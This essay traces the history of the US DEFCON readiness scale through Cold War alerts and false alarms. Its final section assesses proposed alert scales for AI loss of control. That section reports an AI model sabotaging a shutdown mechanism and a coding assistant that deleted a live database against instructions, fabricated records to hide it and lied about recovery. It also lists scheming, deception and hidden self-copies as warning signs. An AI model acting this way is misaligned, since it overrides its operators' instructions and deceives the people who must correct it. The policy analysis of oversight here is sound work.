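# DEFCON readiness levels as a model for AI alert systems

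## How the DEFCON scale works

DEFCON, short for Defense Readiness Condition, is the US military's five-level scale of readiness for war. It runs from DEFCON 5 in normal times to DEFCON 1, when forces are fully ready to fight. People who write about advanced AI sometimes cite it as a model, and the question is whether governments and companies could use a similar scale to decide how to respond to danger from AI.

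A change of DEFCON level is a shorthand order for a particular military command to carry out plans it already has. The system worked this way in the past and, as far as outsiders can tell, still does. It is more bureaucratic than the popular picture of a national danger gauge with one reading at a time.

### One vocabulary for many commands

American leaders repeatedly put forces on alert in the early Cold War, from Berlin in 1948 to Suez and Taiwan in the 1950s, as the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) recounts from declassified records. But each large command had its own terms for its readiness levels. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that guards North America against air attack, had Normal, Increased and Maximum Readiness, which together contained eight conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, feared that so many different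 directives would cause confusion in an emergency, and their planners had been considering a common standard since 1958. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* points to a more immediate cause, a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand in which communications went wrong.

The Joint Chiefs approved the uniform system on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. In their memo, excerpted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), they said they wanted to give the commands below them timely and clear direction and to learn more quickly how ready those commands were. A DEFCON level is therefore both an order to those commands and a status report from them.

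NORAD answered to two governments, so a directive from the American Joint Chiefs did not bind it. It kept its own regulation for the time being and used a conversion table to communicate with Washington. Accounts of that table differ on where to place four subdivisions called Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, and some put Charlie and Delta under DEFCON 4. NORAD's own table puts Alpha and Bravo under DEFCON 3 and Charlie and Delta under DEFCON 2, which makes more sense because all four were grades of "Increased Readiness".

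### What each level requires

The Joint Chiefs defined each level in one sentence. Later writers have added deadlines and descriptions of the threat, which appear here in a separate column.

| Level | Exercise name | Official: the Joint Chiefs' definition | Popular gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal posture, which forces can sustain indefinitely while they train and equip | Lowest perceived threat |
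| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Increased intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension | Everyday procedure for fighting units |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Certain portions of the forces go above normal readiness | Air Force ready to mobilise in 15 minutes |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum; some deployments and selected civil actions may be necessary | One step from nuclear war; forces ready to fight within six hours |
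| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness to execute war plans | Nuclear war is imminent or has begun |

The official definitions describe only what one's own forces should be doing, without mentioning deadlines, an enemy or the likelihood of attack. The exercise names are also official. The online *Encyclopedia of WW3* explains that commanders use them in drills so that nobody mistakes practice for a real change of level, or the reverse.

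Two emergency conditions rank above the numbered scale. A Defense Emergency means that a senior commander or higher authority has confirmed a major attack on US or allied forces, or an open attack on the United States. NORAD's commander declares an Air Defense Emergency when an attack on North America by aircraft or missiles looks probable or has begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* counts these two and the five DEFCONs as seven "alert conditions".

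### How a change of level travels

Authority over DEFCON levels starts at the top of the chain of command, though the exact rules remain secret. In their emergency procedures, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) defined the "National Command Authorities" as the president and the secretary of defense, or their deputies or successors. The chain ran from the president to the secretary and then through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders in the field. The 1984 edition has a paragraph headed "Authority to Declare", but censors removed its text. In practice, the White House and the Joint Chiefs have ordered changes for all forces and for single commands, and commanders have sometimes imposed them on their own units.

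The order to change DEFCON goes out as a coded message. The clearest example comes from Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) draws on a checklist that a SAC wing in Kansas used in 1964. SAC used "Blue Dot" messages to announce preparations, including changes of DEFCON, and "Red Dot" messages to launch the force and send it to its targets. Even DEFCON 1 did not authorise an attack. Bomber crews would go to their aircraft, start the engines, receive a Blue Dot message announcing the new level, then shut the engines down and wait. They needed a separate Red Dot message to fly to their targets.

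People should already know what to do when the level changes. In December 1959, weeks after DEFCON took effect, the Department of Defense (1959) sent the White House a new Emergency Actions File, a set of numbered messages that officials had drafted in advance. One would authorize field commanders to make atomic weapons available to NATO allies. A copy went into the president's emergency pouch.

Lower commands turned such plans into checklists. At DEFCON 3, the battle staff at each SAC base assembled and prepared to disperse the aircraft, bombers stayed within four hours of base, crews worked around the clock to bring more missiles onto alert, and an airborne command post took off. At DEFCON 2, everyone on leave returned, almost all other flights stopped, and officers handed out folders with each bomber's route and targets. These steps are hard to keep up, because stopping those flights also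 stops training. The Joint Chiefs described only DEFCON 5 as indefinitely sustainable, although SAC stayed at DEFCON 4 for many years.

Smithsonian magazine reports that commanders had authority, "within limits", to take steps for readiness and defence beyond those prescribed. It does not specify the limits, but the *Encyclopedia of WW3*, which lists a 2001 military plan among its sources, includes a plausible one. At DEFCON 4 and DEFCON 3, forces were to avoid any measure that might look provocative or disclose operational plans.

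DEFCON levels apply to individual commands, so commands can be at different levels at the same time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Strategic Air Command was at DEFCON 2 while most other forces were at DEFCON 3. In 1976, only US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen such limited alerts since 1959 and only four worldwide ones. Not everyone in the military knows the levels well. When the captain of the battleship *Wisconsin* announced in January 1991 that the ship was at DEFCON 2, one officer looked up the meaning in a spy novel.

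### DEFCON 3 in a missile capsule

In October 1973, the United States went to DEFCON 3 over the Arab-Israeli war. Bruce Blair, later a scholar of nuclear command at Princeton, was then an Air Force launch officer on duty underground at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. According to the National Park Service, an officer in his position was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and was the backup for forty more.

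In Blair's account to Smithsonian magazine, a warbling tone came over the loudspeaker, then a voice told crews to prepare for a coded message. Blair and the other officer on duty took out their binders and grease pencils, decoded the message, and learned that DEFCON 3 was in effect. They verified it with the other launch centres in the squadron and made sure the blast doors were closed. Each then took a launch key and an authentication card from a safe and laid them on the console. The keys and cards stayed there through every shift change until the alert ended two days later. Off-duty crews had orders to stay home.

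The preparations look small, and Blair gave modest reasons for them. They saved a little time, guarded against an officer forgetting the safe's combination under stress, and put the crew "in the right frame of mind". But they also moved the crew closer to launch. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a normal sequence in which officers opened the safe and took out the keys only after verifying a launch order. At DEFCON 3, they already had the keys out. They still needed a launch order, which the change of level did not supply. The procedure did not ask the two officers to judge whether Soviet troops were about to land in Egypt.

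### Who hears about it

The Pentagon does not publish the current level. Military.com's *DEFCON Levels* reports that a senior defence official confirmed this policy in February 2022. The "current DEFCON" shown on some websites is an unofficial estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept secrets within the government too, splitting their emergency procedures into separate volumes so that officers would see only the parts they needed. Secrecy has practical limits, since by DEFCON 2 people outside the military would probably notice that something was going on.

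Canada got a more formal arrangement. In 1959, Canadian officials were growing anxious that flights by nuclear-armed SAC bombers over their territory might set off a war, according to State Department memos collected by the National Security Archive. An agreement between the two governments took effect on 2 October 1959 and covered a related issue, the readiness of NORAD's forces in periods of international tension. If "factors of overriding political significance" were involved, the American Joint Chiefs and Canada's Chiefs of Staff Committee had to agree before NORAD raised its readiness. Each would consult its own political leaders, and the leaders would consult one another in parallel. Meanwhile, NORAD's commander would receive the best available information so that he could anticipate an increase or decrease in readiness.

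The agreement also required the two sides, when they authorised an increase, to decide at the same time whether to announce it and in what terms. They agreed to tell the military chiefs about important training exercises in advance where possible, so that neither government would face public questions unprepared. These procedures suited a crisis that built up over days. For a sudden attack, NORAD's commander could declare an Air Defense Emergency.

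### Judging a warning was a separate job

DEFCON describes how ready U.S. forces are, not whether an attack is coming. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history that the Pentagon commissioned, lists obtaining and assessing early warning and tracking the state of one's own forces as separate functions. Warning had its own procedure, with its own escalating levels of telephone conferences.

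According to a U.S. Senate print on the warning system, infrared satellites first detected the heat of a launch, and the second step was to determine whether the missile threatened North America. NORAD's duty director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference with the NORAD and SAC command posts. The director told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, this happened routinely, whenever a foreign missile was launched.

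If the answer was unclear or worrying, officers moved up to a Threat Assessment Conference. The Missile Attack Conference ranked above it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff specified who should join each call. They listed a different conference for alert conditions, which include DEFCON. This is good evidence that they regarded assessing a threat and setting a level as two decisions.

Officers used the middle level, the Threat Assessment Conference, in real incidents. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* reports that they convened one on 3 October 1979, after a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile. They convened another in March 1980 after launches near the Kurile Islands. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo to the president's national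 security adviser, Odom (1980) explained that such launches were not unusual, but that the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

The separation was incomplete, because a higher level of warning could set forces moving with no change of DEFCON. In one false alarm of the period, screens at the Pentagon showed more than two hundred missiles as having already landed. Officers upgraded the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, and Pacific Command began launching its airborne command post simply because that conference had met. NORAD then reported that there was no attack, since the warning sensors had detected nothing. Events could also move too quickly for the scale to be used. According to Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), a blogger's compilation, several of the closest calls lasted less than ten minutes and nobody ordered a change of level.

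### Readiness, warning and containment

DEFCON is a readiness level, which grades how prepared one's own forces or institutions are to act and can go up or down. The US military later built another readiness scale for attacks on its computer networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations Condition* lays out that scale and recommends actions to raise or lower the whole Defense Department's defensive posture uniformly.

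A warning level grades how serious a threat appears to be, regardless of how anyone has responded to it. In the air defense warnings that ran alongside DEFCON, for example, White meant that an attack by aircraft or missiles was not probable, Yellow that it was highly probable, and Red that it was imminent or under way. In principle, an officer could declare Yellow without any bombers being moved.

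People often confuse readiness levels with warning levels because a serious warning is the usual reason for raising readiness. The difference shows when the actions a readiness level triggers do not suit the threat. On 11 September 2001, the US military went to DEFCON 3 worldwide. Officials knew this was a poor fit for an attack by hijacked airliners, Blair told Smithsonian magazine, but in the first hours it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of US bases. The change also closed the blast doors at NORAD's mountain headquarters and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert. Raising a warning level would have triggered none of these actions, including securing the bases.

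A containment level, by contrast, grades the safeguards that a dangerous object needs. Biosafety levels, the four sets of laboratory precautions for work with biological agents, are a familiar example. A laboratory's level depends on the agent and on what people are doing with it, and does not change with international tension. The precautions stay in place for as long as the work goes on.

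## What happened when the level was raised

The Pentagon first used DEFCON in May 1960, about six months after the scale took effect. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had walked out of a summit in Paris over an American spy flight. Thomas Gates, the US secretary of defense, thought it prudent to move forces from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3, as Burr and Kimball (2022) recount in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. That alert ended quickly, but American forces stayed at higher levels for weeks during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

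### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in western Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval "quarantine" of the island on television on the evening of 22 October, and US forces in most of the world went to DEFCON 3. Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2 at 10:00 a.m. on 24 October, just as the quarantine began, according to Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020). Burr puts this move within hours of Kennedy's speech in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, which is probably a confusion with the general move to DEFCON 3.

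SAC had about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready by 24 October, according to Burr, with 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles to deliver them. At any moment, 65 of the bombers were in the air with nuclear weapons. SAC scattered its B-47 bombers among extra airfields to make them harder to destroy. It also used whatever missiles were available. Contractors stayed on at the sites of the first few Minuteman missiles to keep them working, and nine missiles at Vandenberg, a test and training base in California, joined the war plan.

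SAC's build-up continued after Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012), SAC's ready missiles peaked at 182 on 3 November and its weapons at 2,962 the next day. SAC remained at DEFCON 2 until 21 November and returned to DEFCON 4, its normal condition, on 27 November. Burr, however, dates the end of the high alert to 24 November, the day the scattered B-47s flew home according to Norris.

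No rule set these dates. American officials worried that the Soviet promise was a trick, and the two governments were still arguing over Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba. On 21 November, the Soviet Union announced that its missile forces were going back to normal training, so both sides lowered their alert levels at about the same time.

Europe was an exception from the start because General Lauris Norstad, who commanded US and NATO forces there, did not put them on DEFCON 3. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had urged him to avoid a formal alert, which might have alarmed the allies and provoked Moscow. Many nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe were on quick-reaction alert even in normal times, so not raising the level probably reduced readiness very little.

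Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, went through the military records for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that the Joint Chiefs had ordered SAC to DEFCON 2. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also spoke to his commanders in plain language over SAC's voice network, though nobody in Washington seems to have asked him to. He told them to use calm judgement and to telephone if any instruction was unclear. A well-known story conflates the order with the message, claiming that Power raised the alert without authority and broadcast the order uncoded so that the Soviets would hear it. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis, did much to spread the part about the broadcast. Power may have wanted Moscow to listen in, but his words would also suit a general trying to prevent mistakes.

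The higher readiness level did not give American leaders an accurate picture of what they faced. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, did not believe that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, and the US military was preparing an invasion on that assumption. Most of the warheads had arrived, including warheads for short-range weapons that the Americans did not know were there.

### The alarm at Volk Field

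On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. It was apparently a bear, but the guard took it for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly, and it sounded the klaxon that ordered fighters to take off. Pilots ran to F-106 interceptors armed with nuclear weapons and started down the runway. Duluth got word to Volk Field that there was no attack, and an officer drove out with flashing lights and stopped the planes.

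Sagan tells this story in *The Limits of Safety*, and it shows how an alert can change how people interpret an ordinary fault. At normal readiness, the bad wiring might have caused only an embarrassing scramble. In the crisis, the Air Force had sent interceptors to outlying fields such as Volk and had armed them with nuclear weapons. Pilots had heard there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3, so they took the klaxon to mean war. SAC also had bombers in the air, and a fighter pilot who believed war had begun and did not know the bombers' routes could have mistaken one for the enemy.

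Each precaution made sense by itself. Dispersal protected the fighters, and a ban on drills prevented confusion. Sagan builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to argue that such measures interact in ways nobody has planned for. An alert makes a system more complex and leaves people less time to catch an error before it spreads.

### The night of 24 October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October, Israel had gained the advantage and was tightening its encirclement of Egypt's Third Army, despite a United Nations ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, had privately told the Israelis that he would tolerate some delay in observing the ceasefire. President Nixon was fighting to stay in office during the Watergate scandal. The fullest account of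 what followed is the U.S. Department of Defense's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of an official history that is often unflattering to the officials involved.

At 7:05 p.m., the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, called Kissinger to say Moscow would support sending Soviet and American troops to enforce the ceasefire. Kissinger said the United States would veto the idea. Nixon then called, interrupting the conversation, and talked in great distress about enemies who wanted to destroy him. Kissinger did not tell him about the Soviet proposal.

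At 9:35 p.m., Dobrynin called again and read out a letter to Nixon from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. It repeated the offer of a joint force and added that, if the Americans refused, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president. Haig said no. They spoke again at 10:20, and Haig asked Kissinger to hold the night's meeting at the White House instead of the State Department, so that it would look more like a meeting under the president's authority.

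The meeting began at about 10:40 p.m. The officials in the room, none of them elected, included Kissinger, Haig, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, CIA Director William Colby and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Moorer pointed to signs that the Soviets were preparing to move: seven airborne divisions were on alert, and the airlift of supplies to Egypt had stopped, perhaps to free the aircraft for troops. Kissinger thought Watergate had emboldened the Soviets. The group agreed to raise the alert, and at 11:41 p.m. Moorer ordered US commands around the world to DEFCON 3.

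The officials feared that the Soviets might not notice the raised alert level in time, so they added moves that would be easier to see. Just after midnight, they ordered two aircraft carriers towards the conflict. They also recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division. At 5:40 a.m., a reply to Brezhnev that Nixon had not seen went to the Soviet embassy under his name.

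Nixon's role that night is still not quite settled. Schlesinger later remembered Haig leaving the room and returning with the president's decisions. The U.S. Department of Defense history suggests that either Haig was pretending to consult the president or Schlesinger was maintaining a false story, and it concludes that the president was asleep. Burr and Kimball write that he was drunk. Nixon approved the measures in the morning. On 26 October he told reporters that he had ordered the alert himself "shortly after midnight", although Moorer's order had gone out before midnight.

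Kissinger had hoped to keep the alert from the public. Moorer assured him that this was possible, which amazed Schlesinger, because many of the air-defence forces were reservists whose families would answer the telephone calls ordering them back to base. After three hours' sleep, Kissinger learned from the radio that the news was everywhere. The allies were also unhappy, since only Britain had heard in advance. Burr (2003) notes in *The October War and U.S. Policy* that a cable to the US ambassador at NATO described the night's events without specifically mentioning the change of DEFCON.

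The Soviets detected the alert at once. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise, but he refused. "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first," he said of Nixon. Early in the afternoon of 25 October, the UN Security Council voted to create its own ceasefire force. In his reply, which arrived at 3:40 p.m., Brezhnev ignored the argument over unilateral action and said he had sent 70 Soviet representatives to observe the ceasefire.

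Schlesinger asked whether to lower the level. Kissinger wanted to wait until midnight, because relaxing it right after the vote would make the alert look like a pressure tactic. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC stood down on 25 October. Smithsonian magazine dates the end of the worldwide alert to 26 October. But the fleet in the Mediterranean stayed at DEFCON 3 until mid-November, after it had moved away from the Soviet ships.

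### Did the 1973 alert work?

Kissinger defended the alert, arguing that Soviet troops in Egypt would have started a dangerous series of moves and counter-moves, and that he could not risk treating Brezhnev's letter as an empty threat. Years later, he said that he had not seen it as a bluff "but it made no difference", because the risk was too great either way. The Soviet preparations that Moorer listed were real enough to worry a reasonable person. Soviet troops did not go to Egypt after the United States went on alert.

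Kissinger was less consistent at the time. On the morning after the alert, he told an angry Dobrynin that domestic considerations had been decisive. A few hours later he berated reporters for suggesting the same thing, and that afternoon he told a Chinese diplomat that Brezhnev's letter was a bluff. William Quandt, a member of Kissinger's staff who thought Brezhnev was bluffing, later said that "we wanted to teach him a lesson". That would be a reason for an alert even if there was no intervention to prevent.

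The best evidence against Kissinger comes from the Soviet side. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the crisis in Moscow, wrote that nobody in the Politburo intended to send forces or expected the Americans to react militarily. Brezhnev had added the sentence about unilateral steps himself, to push Washington into restraining Israel. The Soviets also only dimly understood Watergate. Burr concludes that both sides overreacted, and the Pentagon's historians treat the threat as a bluff. *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, goes further, arguing that the alert had no deterrent effect because the Soviets did not plan to intervene.

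Israelyan's account is one insider's recollection, written long afterwards, and a fuller Soviet archive could complicate it. Still, it bears directly on what Moscow intended, whereas the absence of Soviet troops fits both theories equally well. It seems likely that nobody had ordered the intervention the alert was meant to deter. The officials in the Situation Room could not have known this, and some response was defensible. A worldwide nuclear alert is harder to defend, since they were also sending a firm letter, moving carriers and readying paratroops. It also carried a risk they did not control, because Soviet forces would have been mobilising as well if Brezhnev had taken his colleagues' advice.

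### Alerts as signals

Nixon had tried a nuclear alert as a signal once before, in October 1969. He wanted to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions, so he secretly ordered nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. Near the end, SAC flew bombers with nuclear weapons over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch. The Soviets did not help with Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest the Soviets may have found the alert pointless or not credible, because there was no crisis between the two countries at the time. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Sagan and Suri call the operation "the worst of all worlds", meaning both ineffective and dangerous.

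The alert in Korea in August 1976 was easier to understand. North Korean soldiers had killed two American officers with axes in a fight over trimming a poplar tree in the border zone. US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3, and three days after the killings a work party went in to cut down the tree while American bombers and fighters appeared on North Korean radar. The North Koreans did not fight. The alert readied forces for a particular operation, and the North Koreans could see its purpose. An infantryman who was there still thought the two sides had come very close to war.

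Nobody can separate the effect of DEFCON 2 in 1962 from that of the quarantine, the threat of invasion and the secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Fear of losing control pushed both leaders towards a settlement. The alert made losing control more likely and surely added to their fear of it.

On 11 September 2001, the United States moved its forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, with no opposing government to impress. The level fitted the situation poorly, but raising it was a quick way to secure military bases. It also set off routines for keeping the government running after a nuclear attack, which restricted the movements of the president and vice president. A worldwide alert could easily have worried Russia. In 1973, Dobrynin had to phone to demand an explanation. In 2001, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, spoke to President Putin by phone, and she later recalled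 telling him that American forces were going on alert. Putin already knew, and told her that Russian forces were standing down from an exercise.

### Tired crews and local decisions

An alert also makes immediate demands on the people who carry it out. In 1973, Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire summoned Ed MacNeil, one of the two crew members of an FB-111A bomber, at 1:30 a.m. At 7 a.m., he and his navigator received folders with their secret war orders. Neither man was allowed to be alone with a folder until the aircraft was formally on alert, so neither could sleep, or even go to the toilet, without the other. The bomber was not ready until 6:30 that evening. By then, MacNeil wrote, they had slept less than two hours in the previous 36. If the crisis had worsened, they might next have had to fly the heaviest aircraft he had ever handled to another airfield in bad weather. The rule that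 kept them awake protected the war plans, and in normal times it would have been little burden.

The same order had much less effect elsewhere. American ships in the Mediterranean were already shadowing Soviet ones at close range, and DEFCON 3 changed little for them. On Guam, B-52 crews ran to their aircraft thinking it was another exercise. The only odd thing was that the senior officers who usually watched were absent.

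Leaders in Washington have rarely had a clear view of such details. Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, studied the alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 and was troubled by how loosely civilian leaders understood and controlled the military operations they had started. *The Limits of Safety* describes an example from Vandenberg, the California base whose missiles had joined the war plan in 1962. On 26 October, at the height of the crisis, the base launched an Atlas missile over the Pacific because the people running the test programme had kept to their schedule. No one had disobeyed an order, but the Soviets might have known that Vandenberg was now part of the nuclear force without knowing that this launch was a test.

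Local discretion could also help. Norstad's caution in Europe lowered the risk of provoking Moscow, and people at Volk Field stopped the fighters. It is hard to write a plan that permits this kind of judgement but rules out harmful discretion.

### False warnings

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, SAC lost contact with both its missile-warning radars and the Air Defense Command, which could have meant that an attack had destroyed them. Power ordered bombers towards the runways. According to a newspaper account, *4-Minute Nightmare*, the lines came back after just over four minutes, and the radars were unharmed. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Within 12½ minutes of the first order, half its force was waiting to take off, but SAC had done nothing irreversible.

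The best-documented false alarms came in 1979 and 1980, when US forces were not on a crisis alert. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet missile attack somehow got from a test into the live displays at NORAD, and the same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces what happened next in declassified papers. Officers checked the data directly from the satellites and radars and found no launches.

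In June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip apparently failed at NORAD. Routine messages to other command posts normally gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, SAC's screens showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Again the sensors showed nothing unusual. The false warning recurred on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault. Some crews started their engines again, but a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers handled it without calling a threat assessment conference. NORAD had launched fighters in November but launched none on 3 June, which also suggests that it had learned from the earlier false alarm.

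The most famous detail of these episodes is doubtful. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles and was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned the report was false. The call is usually dated to November 1979, but Daryl Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. Notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, which became public in 2020, raise doubts about whether it happened. Brzezinski may have merged two incidents. A separate call to Odom is better supported. The Pentagon told him that a warning system had detected a submarine missile launch off Oregon, and according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he had left.

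Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, warned the president to expect more false alerts but said that the people who read the data would prevent any irretrievable action. That human check did work each time, largely because the sensors were separate from the computers that had failed.

Sagan thought officials were too quick to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of questioning the design of the whole system. The alarms had also come at lucky moments. If one had coincided with a real Soviet missile test, or with a crisis like that of 1962, the officers on duty might have been more nervous and let the bombers take off. Soviet officers would then have had to work out why American bombers were in the air. Brezhnev complained to Carter after the November incident, and Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about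 them disturbed him.

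## Alert scales proposed for AI

Few people seem to have explicitly proposed a DEFCON for AI. The most literal attempt is a short forum post that suggests an "AI Development Readiness Condition", running from 5 for the early stages of AI to 1 for imminent threats. Despite its name, the scale grades the progress of AI rather than anyone's readiness. The post does not specify what would change the level, who would change it or what anyone would then have to do.

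*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a more developed proposal. It cites DEFCON as one model for its scale, alongside Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. Other researchers have drawn graded responses from other sources, such as nuclear escalation theory and the reporting rules for disease outbreaks.

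### Five warning levels for loss of control

The Institute's scale covers loss of control, which its authors describe as a hypothetical state. An AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. To watch for this, they borrow a method called "indications and warning", which US intelligence developed in the early Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An indicator is something to look for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators:

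- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or other outside resources beyond what the operator allowed.
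- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A game-playing system that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level kept running to that end after researchers moved the coin.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

The warning levels depend on where these behaviours appear, how often, and in what combination. The numbers run the opposite way from DEFCON's.

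| Level | Colour and name | What observers have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Green, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 | Orange, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system; or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
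| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has pursued its own goals with cascading effects |

The scale includes no recommended response at any level. Its levels are intended as thresholds for a stronger response, and later publications are promised on how to reduce the risk. It is therefore a warning scale, whereas DEFCON grades readiness. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that this step depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 3 they can, and at Level 4 that ability may start to break down.

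The levels proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are hard to apply, even to their own evidence. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm. The conditions for Level 4 ("severe") are separated by semicolons and a final "and/or", so it is unclear whether one is enough or all are required. If one is enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025 because of an incident that they call isolated and quickly contained. If all are required, a single very serious event might not qualify. Judged by Verma's question about reversal, the case would probably rank lower, since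 the operators could still intervene.

The authors decline to judge the current level. It cannot be 0, because they report having already found all seven indicators. They also set no time after which an old incident stops counting, so it is hard to see how the level would ever fall.

### Starting an emergency response

A warning level is more useful if someone has decided what to do when it changes. In July 2025, the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found that nobody had decided this for loss of control. AI companies' published safety policies had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

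They also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best, which makes a threshold difficult to write. They recommend that governments and developers first agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and that developers also write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

An earlier proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), came closer to DEFCON's prewritten plans. It urged the US government to prepare plans for specific AI emergencies, choose triggers for activating them and hold regular drills. In one of its scenarios, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control. The paper says that within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government should halt the system's development, secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and convene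 AI and national security experts. The signs might come from tests, interviews with company staff or whistleblowers. No measurement would start the plan automatically, so an official would still have to judge whether the signs were strong enough.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, supplies the graded responses that the Institute's scale lacks. He sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption the response would justify:

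- **Class 0** allows local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre.
- **Class 1** allows officials to shut down groups of data centres, cut network connections or disable autonomous robots.
- **Class 2** allows an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. This could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so it would require very strong evidence and the highest political authority.

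The ladder comes from nuclear strategists of the 1960s, but Gruetzemacher uses it more to keep responses proportionate and decide who must authorise them than to send signals to an opponent. For accidents, he favours automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against a hostile AI system, he would keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. This is a kind of stand-down rule, and it is demanding because a hostile system might hide copies of itself and wait.

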